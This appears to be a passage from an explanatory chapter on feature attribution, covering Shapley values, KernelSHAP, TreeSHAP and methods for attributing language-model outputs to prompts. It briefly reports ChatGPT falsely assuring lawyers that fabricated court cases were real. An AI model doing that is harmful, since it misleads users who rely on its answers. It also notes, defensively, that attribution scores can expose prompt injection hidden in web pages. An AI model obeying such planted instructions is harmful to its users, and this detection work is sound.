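Many orders share the same calculation, because a feature's effect on arrival depends on which features came before it and not on their sequence. Grouping the orders by the set S of earlier arrivals gives the usual formula:

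φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which are similar to those behind Integrated Gradients. Efficiency is the game-theory name for completeness, dummy is the same in both, and additivity is linearity for a plain sum of two models. Symmetry is stricter here because it requires equal attributions for any two features that add the same amount to every set, even if their values differ.

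Only one rule satisfies all the axioms. Any table of values is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed value when every feature in some group is present and zero otherwise. The loan table is the sum of two, one with a value of 12 when lateness and debt are both present and one with a value of −4 when the job is present. The axioms determine every attribution in a simple game. Dummy gives zero to features outside the group, symmetry gives those inside it equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. By additivity, a feature's attribution for the whole table is the sum of its attributions in the simple games.

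Symmetry also explains why lateness gets 6 here but 8 from Integrated Gradients. The Shapley value compares only the model's output with a feature present and with it absent. Lateness and debt have the same effect in that comparison, so the square in the formula doesn't change how the 12 is divided between them.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought these results together under the name SHAP. They showed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier Shapley-based methods all explain a prediction as a sum of terms, one per present feature. They proved that, within this class, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that absent features get an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every set as before, the feature's attribution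 does not fall.

The Saabas method, an older and popular method for decision trees, violates consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small trees that score patients for a disease. Model A returns 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same except that a cough adds 10 points. The Saabas method follows the tree from the top and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average prediction. Model A splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms the average moves from 20 to 40 to 80, and cough gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, so the average moves from 25 to 50 to 90, and cough gets only 25, even though Model B relies on cough more than Model A does. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so its attribution for cough rises from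 30 in Model A to 35 in Model B.

The same paper asked 34 people recruited online to divide Model A's 60-point increase between the two symptoms, and the most common answer was an equal split. This is some evidence that symmetry matches intuition, though only for a puzzle with two features. It suggests that people find such an attribution plausible but doesn't show that the attribution is faithful to the model.

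The uniqueness theorem guarantees a single attribution only once someone has chosen the value function, and a different choice leads to different Shapley values. The axioms also don't establish that a feature's fair share of the prediction measures its relevance, and some logicians dispute that it does.

### KernelSHAP

The exact formula needs v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets of features. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and 30 have over a billion. If each run takes a thousandth of a second, explaining a single prediction with 30 features would take about 12 days. The oldest way to reduce this work is to average over a few randomly drawn orders. The typical error then halves each time the number of orders quadruples.

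Lundberg and Lee found a second route through LIME. A weighted linear fit returns the Shapley values exactly if it has no penalty on the number of features and each set has the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both predictions exactly. For our applicant, this means b₀ = 0 and attributions that add up to 8. The other six sets weigh ⅓ each. Because the total is fixed, we can write each squared error in terms of a single attribution:

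- lateness alone: a_u²; debt and job: (12 − a_u)²
- debt alone: a_d²; lateness and job: (12 − a_d)²
- job alone: (a_j + 4)²; lateness and debt: (a_j + 4)²

The first line is smallest at a_u = 6, the second at a_d = 6 and the third at a_j = −4, so the fit returns the Shapley values.

The equal-weight fit returned the same numbers only because the loan formula combines at most two features at a time. Equal weights produce the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all sets of the other features instead of over all orders of adding features. If a term worth 12 required three features, each would get 4 under the Shapley value and 3 under the Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf shares would add up to 9 instead of 12.

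With ten features, a set containing one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times that of a set containing five. Nearly full sets show the effect of removing a feature, as occlusion does, and nearly empty sets show the effect of a feature almost on its own. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to nearly full sets.

In practice, KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits the line to those, filling in absent features as though all features were independent. One fit estimates all the attributions. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one with 10 features and one with 100, KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than sampling random orders did to reach the same accuracy. LIME's values sometimes differed substantially from the Shapley values.

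### TreeSHAP

Decision trees allow an exact shortcut for computing v(S). We start at the top of the tree and follow the patient's value at each split on a present feature. When a split uses an absent feature, we take both branches and weight each by the share of training examples that went that way. Doing this separately for every set takes time proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ, where T is the number of trees and L is the largest number of leaves in any tree.

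TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper, handles all the sets in one descent. At each leaf it needs only the proportion of sets of each size that arrive there, because the weight in the Shapley formula depends on the size of S and not on its members. Features that are not on the path to a leaf do not affect that leaf's share, so the number of features to track is at most the tree's depth D. The time falls to T × L × D². Additivity allows the program to explain each tree separately and add the results. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds, whereas the direct method would have had to go through 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

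The values are exact for this treatment of absent features. KernelSHAP treats absent features differently, so two programs that both report SHAP values can give different numbers for the same prediction.

### Faster estimates for other models

Most models have no such shortcut. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines the two older approximations, random sampling and regression. It replaces KernelSHAP's linear model with any type of model whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a collection of decision trees. The trees learn to predict the original model's output from the mask, and sampling corrects for their prediction error. Because Shapley values are additive, those of the original model equal those of the trees plus those of the prediction error. If the trees fit well, the prediction error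 is small and so is the noise from sampling it. By the paper's own measurements, the error in the estimated Shapley values can be 11 times lower than with random orders, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP, the previous best.

A more radical option is to train a second network to produce the explanation in one pass. Covert and colleagues expected more methods to do this, because it could make removal-based methods as fast as gradient-based ones. This shifts the computation to training the second network, whose explanations are also approximations.

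### Regions instead of pixels

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, and hiding one pixel rarely changes a prediction. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the computation, but the choice of patches affects the result. LIME divides the image once, before running the model, so if a patch covers both a dog and a sofa, no later step can separate them.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of regions instead of using a fixed division. Starting from single pixels, it repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions that score lowest on a combination of colour range, area and perimeter, until one region covers the whole image. It then works down from the top of the tree, always splitting the region with the highest total attribution. Each split takes two more runs of the model, and the process stops at a set limit of, say, 100 or 1,000 runs. SHAP's standard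 image explainer works the same way but cuts rectangles in half. Exploring every branch to depth d takes on the order of 4ᵈ runs, so a tree that isolates the dog in a few cuts saves many runs.

Both explainers use the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that always adds the parts of a region consecutively. This requires fewer model runs but can change the attributions. For example, if two of the three features needed for the term worth 12 are in one region, those two get 3 each and the third gets 6, instead of 4 each, because the credit is first split equally between the region and the feature outside it.

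Rashid and colleagues report faster convergence than with rectangles, and the 20 participants in their user study preferred the new maps. That preference needs careful interpretation because only the number assigned to each region comes from the network. The region borders come from the colours in the photograph, so a neat outline around the dog is not evidence that the network uses the outline.

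*MorphoSHAP* by Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) focuses on the choice of unit. They argue that changing the units changes the players of the game, and therefore the explanation. Their players are connected light or dark shapes, each labeled by size and geometry, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure. KernelSHAP estimates their contributions. Unlike pixels, these labels mean the same thing in every image, so a developer can check across a whole dataset whether a class depends on small circles.

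The shapes may be nested, however, and a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is present. A circle inside two larger shapes can change the picture only if it is added before both, which happens in a third of the orders. Its low score may reflect its position in the hierarchy as much as its importance to the network.

### When features act jointly

Suppose a second lender computes its score as 3u + 2d − 4j. Our applicant gets 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 there too, and her Shapley values are again (6, 6, −4). But if she paid off her debts, her score would fall by 6 at the second lender and by 12 at the first. We cannot distinguish the two models using one number per feature, because a joint effect has to be split between the features involved.

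An interaction index reports the joint part separately. Its building block is what two features add together beyond what they add separately:

∇ᵢⱼ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For lateness and debt at the first lender, this is 12 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 12 without the job and 8 − (−4) − (−4) + (−4) = 12 with it. Lundberg and colleagues take a weighted average over all sets S, as in the Shapley value, and give half to each feature of the pair. Whatever remains of a feature's Shapley value is its main effect. The result is a table whose rows add up to the Shapley values:

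| | Lateness | Debt | Job | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Debt | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Job | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

The main effects are on the diagonal. Lateness and debt contribute nothing separately, and all 12 points come from their combination. At the second lender, the diagonal would be 6, 6 and −4, with zeros everywhere else.

A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, too many for a person to read, and computing this extra detail for decision trees increases the running time by a factor of n over TreeSHAP.

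Pairwise effects can also mislead when a term needs three features. For the term worth 12, each pair has a joint effect of 6, split equally between its two members. Each feature gets 3 from each of its two pairs, or 6 in total, but its Shapley value is only 4. Its main effect must therefore be −2 so that its row sums to 4. A user would conclude that each feature lowers the score by itself, when none of them has any effect without the other two.

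## How are a language model's outputs attributed to its input?

Every method so far explains a model that returns a number, but a language model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token and adds it to the text. To attribute an answer to a prompt, we first have to decide which number to divide among the parts of the prompt.

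### From a text to a number

The narrowest output to attribute is the probability of one token. This suits a question with a one-word answer, but a summary of 40 tokens would need 40 separate attributions. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. The method keeps the response fixed, deletes part of the input and recomputes this probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything new. The same method can explain a single sentence of the response.

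Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. For these, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the model's answer to the altered prompt is to its original answer. One measure, BERTScore, matches the tokens of the two texts by meaning. For news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarization model, the rankings based on BERTScore had a correlation of only 0.58 with those based on probabilities. The researchers recommend using probabilities wherever a model provides them.

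In their own user study of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, however, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced a summary, and 35% chose the version based on probabilities. These opinions show which explanation the practitioners found more plausible, not which was more faithful to the model.

### Units of text and the gaps they leave

A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole retrieved document. Small units increase the computation needed to explain a long text, and they split up phrases that only have a meaning together.

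To remove a unit, programs delete it, replace it with a placeholder or block the model from attending to it. All three can produce inputs unlike anything people write. If we delete "in" from "born and raised in Houston", the output may change because the grammar is broken rather than because the word carried information. Deleting "never" from "her acting never fails to impress" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Removing whole sentences is safer, although a later "she" can lose the name it refers to.

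Deleting text from the input also can't remove what the model learned in training. If the model learned where Beyoncé was born, it may give the right answer without the sentence that states her birthplace. That sentence then gets a score near zero, which is correct if the score is meant to measure what led to the answer.

### ContextCite: a sparse linear model over sentences

ContextCite adapts LIME to a model that answers questions about a supplied text:

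1. Make random copies of the text, each of which keeps any given sentence with a probability of ½.
2. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original response and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, so a linear model can predict it without running into impossible values.
3. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero.
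4. Use the coefficients as the attribution.

LASSO reduces the number of model runs needed. In one example, the researchers used 32 copies of a text with 98 sentences. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, but LASSO can come close if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually the case. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out (occlusion, one sentence at a time) on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One likely reason is that occlusion overlooks redundant features, whereas some random copies lack both of two sentences that state the same fact. *AttriBoT* (2024) instead reduces the computation leave-one-out needs, for example by replacing the model under study with a smaller one, but smaller replacements give less faithful attributions.

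A high score means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, not that the sentence supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should score high even though it contradicts the statement, whereas an ordinary citation would miss it. The scores therefore also reveal prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the model will read. In tests with two types of attack, the hidden instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

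### MExGen: from sentences down to phrases

ContextCite works with units of one size, while MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units and divides only the important ones. It scores every sentence, splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and scores the resulting mixture again. Suppose an article has 30 sentences of five phrases each, and scoring each unit takes ten runs of the model. Scoring all 150 phrases would take 1,500 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300. Splitting the top three then leaves 27 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 420 runs to score, for a total of 720.

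The scores can come from leave-one-out or from variants of LIME and the Shapley value that remove only a few units at a time. These variants run the model roughly five to ten times per unit, whereas LIME by default runs it thousands of times regardless of the input's length.

To compare methods, the researchers deleted the highest-scoring units until a fifth of the text was gone and measured how much the output changed. MExGen scored higher than PartitionSHAP, SHAP's own explainer for long texts, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was 57.0 to 38.5, for Llama-3-8B answering questions. PartitionSHAP scored higher in the remaining combination, 33.2 to 32.1.

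Plain leave-one-out came within 2.5 points of the best MExGen variant every time. Standard LIME did clearly worse in the one comparison available, even with the same units and a similar number of runs. Staying close to the original text therefore seems to matter more than the formula, at least in a test that deletes no more than a fifth of the text.

Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CafGa* that MExGen can miss an important phrase inside a sentence that scored low in the first round. Their tool lets the user choose which units of text to score. In their example, GPT-4o mini advises a customer against a restaurant, and scoring whole sentences highlights two long ones. The user then separates out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", and the new scores show that the model relied on the restaurant serving nothing else. A fidelity score based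 on deletion rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

Ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four experts compared them with automatic ones from MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts found the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. People who choose their own units risk confirmation bias, so CafGa displays the fidelity score next to the explanation.

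### SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding words that act together

In "her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although neither word is positive without the other. Interaction indices can score the two words as a pair, but they check every combination of words, and a 100-word text has about 75 million groups of five.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid the search by assuming that few combinations matter. They write the model's output for any masked input as a sum of terms, one for each set T of features:

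f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T)

Here S is the set of masked features, and F(T) is the coefficient of the term for T. Masking a feature flips the sign of every term that contains it. If F(T) is positive for the pair "never" and "fails", the pair's term is therefore positive when both words are present or both are masked, and negative when only one is masked. If this term were the whole output, both words would have a Shapley value of zero, because adding either one raises the score as often as it lowers it.

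There are 2ⁿ terms, almost all of them close to zero. SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

1. It runs the model on a structured family of masks that sorts the terms into groups and measures the sum of each group. Because large terms are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. It shifts the masks and measures again. A term changes sign if the shift affects an odd number of its features.
3. It reads off the features in each large term from the pattern of sign changes. The shifts follow an error-correcting code, the kind that recovers a message from a noisy radio signal, so small errors don't spoil the result.

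For 100 features, this takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features need about one and a half times as many. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods. In one text of 128 sentences, its top three-way combination was the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

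SPEX also helped to diagnose an error by GPT-4o mini. The researchers changed the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle, so that the trolley was moving away from the people on the track, and the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the combination of "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" was harmful, which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

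*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls about tenfold. They found that when a large combination of features matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. More than 80% of the subsets one feature smaller were also among the top terms. Decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep the trees' accuracy. Running time fell less, about threefold for one model and fivefold for another.

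Butler and colleagues add that SHAP predicts outputs under random masks worse than a constant would. But this test puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because random masks remove about half the text and the Shapley formula gives such inputs little weight. LASSO and ProxySPEX, by contrast, are fitted to the kind of mask the test uses.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many combinations matter, and that a list of combinations is slow to read.

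### AttnLRP: relevance through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation does not require deleting parts of the input, but its rules for simple networks do not cover attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models. For each token, an attention head computes a weight for every token it can attend to and outputs the weighted sum of values computed from those tokens. Both the weights and the values depend on the input.

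Suppose an attention head gives two tokens the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 2 and 10. Its output is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If we apply gradient times input to this step, the weights and the values each get 2.8, which adds up to 5.6. This is the same double counting as in the loan example, and halving each share brings the total back to 2.8.

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024, which corrects for attention in the backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) gives the efficient form as R = x ⊙ ∇̃f(x), the input multiplied by a gradient with modified rules for attention, normalization and activation functions. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, however long the prompt is. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers had special rules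 only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the other main component of each layer. A program that reports "LRP" for a language model may therefore use either an early version or AttnLRP.

### Can attention weights serve as attributions?

Attention weights require no extra computation, and a high weight suggests that the model used a token. One reason to doubt this evidence is that the weights can exaggerate how much more one token contributes than another. In the example above, the two tokens have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 but contribute 1.8 and 1.0 to the output.

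*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) summarises the 2019 objections to using attention weights as attributions. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlate poorly with gradients and can often be changed substantially without changing the output. Serrano and Smith found that an attention weight helps predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict this effect better.

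The finding about changed weights is weaker evidence than it seems. If two sentences contain the same fact, moving attention from one to the other may not change the answer, even though the model originally used the first. Disagreement between attention and gradients is also hard to interpret, because gradients have faults too. Deleting parts of the input and measuring the effect is a more direct test, and its results depend on the model. In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all heads performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

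AT2, the method from the 2025 paper, gives each attention head its own coefficient, because attention tracks relevant facts in only some heads. A source's score is the sum of its attention weights, each multiplied by the coefficient for that head. The researchers learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples with 32 random deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. Explaining a new answer then takes less than half as long as one forward pass. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many deletions for each answer, even on a Phi model where averaged attention failed.

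This supports a limited defence of attention. The weights contain enough information to predict the effect of deletions, but someone has to measure that effect first to find out which heads to trust.

### Why a model's own account is not an attribution

Asking the model which parts of the prompt mattered is easier, but Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the reply is not an explanation of the model. The model produces the reply as it does any other text, by predicting likely next tokens, and does not consult a record of the calculation behind its first answer. In Sarkar's example, a group of New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, and it assured them that they were, although the cases did not exist.

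While a transformer writes such a reply, it can attend to internal values it computed for earlier tokens, so part of the underlying process may be accessible. Sarkar therefore goes too far in concluding that the reply cannot reflect that process even by accident. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the reply uses those values, whereas an attribution follows from the model's calculations or its measured responses.

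Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested such replies by numbering the units of news articles and asking two models to rank the units that had mattered most for their summaries. For Granite-3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model, deleting the units that MExGen ranked highest changed the probability of the summary at least twice as much as deleting the model's own choices. The gap was smaller for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. On one dataset its ranking scored 13.5, the same as leave-one-out, and the best MExGen variant scored 14.1. However, a model could produce a good ranking without insight into its own workings, since any careful reader can guess which sentences a summary draws on.

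### Newer models and reasoning steps

Most of these experiments used models with at most 20 billion parameters, and even DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini are old by late-2026 standards. The number of runs depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model, so the run counts below should still apply. The finding that few sentences or combinations matter is empirical, so it needs checking again on each new model.

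| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MExGen | output text | about 5–10 runs per unit |
| ContextCite | probability of the response | 32–256 runs |
| SPEX | a score for each masked input | about 20,000 runs for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | a score for each masked input | about a tenth of SPEX |
| AttnLRP | the whole network | one forward and one backward pass |
| AT2 | internal states | under half a forward pass, after about 64,000 training runs |

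Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, so these steps can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Deleting steps can show whether they did. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry treated the sentences of the reasoning as features, alongside any supplied text. AT2 again beat gradients and averaged attention.

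Such scores can understate the prompt's influence. Suppose a sentence in an article lists field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and the model writes "the shortest is 21" in its reasoning before answering "21". If we delete that sentence but keep the reasoning, the answer remains likely, so the article gets almost no credit for a fact that came from it. Having the model redo its reasoning for every altered prompt would fix this, but each run would take much longer and the answers would vary by chance. CafGa, which also has the model write new answers, requests ten for each altered input to average out this variation.

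## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

We now have five different explanations of the loan applicant's score of 8. For lateness, debt and years in the job, Integrated Gradients gave (8, 4, −4), the Shapley value (6, 6, −4), occlusion (12, 12, −4), gradient times input (24, 12, −4) and the plain gradient (12, 4, −4). All five are calculated correctly. They give the same value for years in the job but differ on lateness and debt, which share the term u²d. We can trace each difference to its source because we have the formula, but a loan officer with two conflicting charts of a neural network's prediction can't.

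### How often methods conflict, and what users do

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 often got conflicting results. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the prediction. Instead, they compared the top five to ten features, along with their signs and order.

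The researchers turned these habits into measures. Suppose chart A lists lateness (+), debt (+), job (−), age (−) and savings (−), while chart B lists lateness (+), debt (−), age (−), job (−) and rent (+).

| Measure | Share of the top features that | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | appear in both lists | 4/5 |
| Sign agreement | appear in both with the same sign | 3/5 |
| Rank agreement | appear in both at the same position | 2/5 |
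| Signed rank agreement | match in sign and position | 1/5 |

Two further measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods rank in the same order, apply to any set of features the user cares about.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Their data included COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They used enough samples for the attributions to settle, so random noise explains little of the disagreement they found. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, and stronger still on news sentences, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth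 of the top words.

Chance explains part of this pattern. COMPAS has only seven features, so two random lists of five share 71% of their entries on average, and high feature agreement there means little. Two random rankings put the same feature at a given position one time in 7 on COMPAS and one time in 20 on German Credit.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole image regions, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 when both scored single pixels. The two pairs differ in both the methods and the units scored, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the gap. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the study's main text contains no such overall figure.

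In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting charts for COMPAS predictions and chose which they would rely on. They picked KernelSHAP in 67% of conflicts and gradient times input in 7%, presumably counting only conflicts that included the method. A third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Almost as many concerned whether a chart matched the participant's intuition, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Another 23% were that people normally use LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

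Fourteen of the paper's participants had encountered conflicts between methods in their own work. Twelve of them (86%) described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving the conflicts. The other two proposed measuring fidelity.

### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreement to five choices. Software usually sets these by default, and finished charts rarely show them. The earlier examples of the loan score and the small networks show how much each choice can matter.

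| Choice | Question it settles | Effect in an earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Compared with which input? | The job's contribution was −4 or +16 |
| Value function | What does the model return when a feature is absent? | None so far, because we always used zeros |
| Path | By what route does the baseline become the input? | Debt got 4 of the 12 points on the straight line and all 12 on another path |
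| Neighbourhood | Which altered inputs count, and how heavily? | Lateness got 6 or 8 in the LIME calculation |
| Propagation rule | How does a unit divide its relevance? | Two versions of one LRP rule gave (3, −1) and (1.5, −0.5) |

The baseline and the value function deserve a closer look because they can change an attribution even when everyone uses the same method.

### Compared with whom?

Our applicant's Shapley values of (6, 6, −4) compare her with someone who has no late payments, no debt and no time in the job. If we compare her instead with someone who is one month late, owes one month's income and has just started work (u = 1, d = 1, j = 0), the comparison score is 1. Changing lateness to her value adds 3 points if done before changing debt and 9 if done after, for an average of 6. Changing debt adds 2 points if done before changing lateness and 8 if done after, for an average of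 5. The attribution is now (6, 5, −4), which adds up to 7, the difference between her score of 8 and the comparison score of 1.

Lateness and debt are no longer tied, although the applicant and the model are the same. The gap between methods also changes. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients gives about (6.33, 4.67, −4), so it now differs from the Shapley value on lateness by a third of a point instead of 2 points.

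A baseline can also hide a feature completely. If the comparison is with someone who is equally late but has no debt and no time in the job, lateness gets 0 and debt gets all 12. This baseline has a score of 0, like the original, so checking that the attributions add up correctly would not reveal that the baseline had changed.

The same thing happens with images. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on a dark pupil or a shadow. Sarpong and Commey consider the black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. Those baselines can also miss pixels the network relies on. For example, blurring barely changes an area of uniform colour, so the pixels there get attributions close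 to zero.

Some argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher hides the choice or claims that the result is the only correct attribution. I think this is right, and it suggests choosing a baseline that fits the question being asked. If an applicant asks why the lender refused her when it accepted others, the explanation should compare her with accepted applicants. A baseline of all zeros would compare her with a person who may not exist.

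### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

We can replace absent features with values from real applicants and average the predictions, instead of using one baseline. The marginal value function, which some papers call interventional or unconditional, draws those values without regard to the remaining features. The conditional value function draws them only from applicants who have the same values for the remaining features. The two functions agree when the features are independent, but real features rarely are.

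In the simplest case where they differ, a lender's table has two columns, x₁ and x₂, that always hold the same value. It is 1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest. The model is f = x₁ and ignores the other column. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the predictions are:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

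Only the third row differs. Here x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the conditional prediction is already 1. The marginal value function does not use this link and averages over both values of x₁. The marginal Shapley values are therefore (1, 0) and the conditional ones (½, ½).

Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Marginal values correctly show that f never uses x₂, but they depend on how the model scores combinations that no applicant has, such as x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1. A second model, 6x₁ − 5x₂, gives every real applicant the same score as f, yet its marginal values are (6, −5). Conditional values are (½, ½) for both models because they don't depend on those combinations, but a developer can't tell from them which column the model uses.

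Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the use of marginal values. They blame the confusion on a failure to distinguish observing a value from setting it. If we observe x₂ = 1 in an applicant's file, we learn something about x₁. If we type a 1 into the x₂ column, x₁ doesn't change. Dropping a feature is closer to setting a value, so they conclude that the absent features should keep their ordinary distribution. They add that SHAP's original theory called for conditional values and that its software used marginal ones as an approximation. Others then tried to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues think made the method worse.

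According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management, because marginal values are computed by running the model on implausible inputs and can be very large for strongly correlated features. The 6 and −5 above are an example. Citing Kumar and colleagues among others, Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which explanation is correct without saying what it is for. They recommend marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how informative a feature is about the prediction.

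The purpose of the explanation can matter a great deal. Suppose x₂ is a legally protected characteristic and x₁ is a harmless-looking column that matches it exactly. Marginal values give the protected characteristic zero, so an auditor might look no further. Conditional values give it half the score, although the model never uses it. Neither result is enough to determine whether the lender discriminates, but only the conditional values show the auditor that the two columns are linked.

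*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which sets each feature to its value and lets the other features change as they would in the world. If x₂ is a copy of x₁, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and the result is (1, 0). If x₁ is the copy, setting x₂ also changes x₁, and the result is (½, ½). We can't tell from the data which case we are in, because the columns are identical in both, so someone has to supply the causal knowledge.

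Conditional values are also harder to compute because they require estimating how the absent features behave given every possible set of present ones, and that estimate may be wrong. The version of TreeSHAP that follows both branches at a split, which Sarpong and Commey describe as conditional, only roughly approximates these values. For a tree that splits on x₁ alone, it averages the two branches whenever x₁ is absent and returns the attributions (1, 0).

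### Fitting lines to different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods solve versions of one problem. Each fits a linear model g to the original model f over a set of altered inputs, its neighbourhood:

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here x₀ is the explained input, ξ is the random alteration and ℓ measures the error of g. Some methods match the model's outputs, and others match its slopes.

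| Altered inputs | Match outputs | Match slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the features | C-LIME, a variant of LIME | SmoothGrad; the gradient, as the noise shrinks to zero |
| All features multiplied by one random factor from 0 to 1 | | Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline; gradient times input, as the factor approaches 1 |
| Some features set to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | |

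The link is easy to see for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients. The average of many slopes is the single slope with the smallest total squared distance to them.

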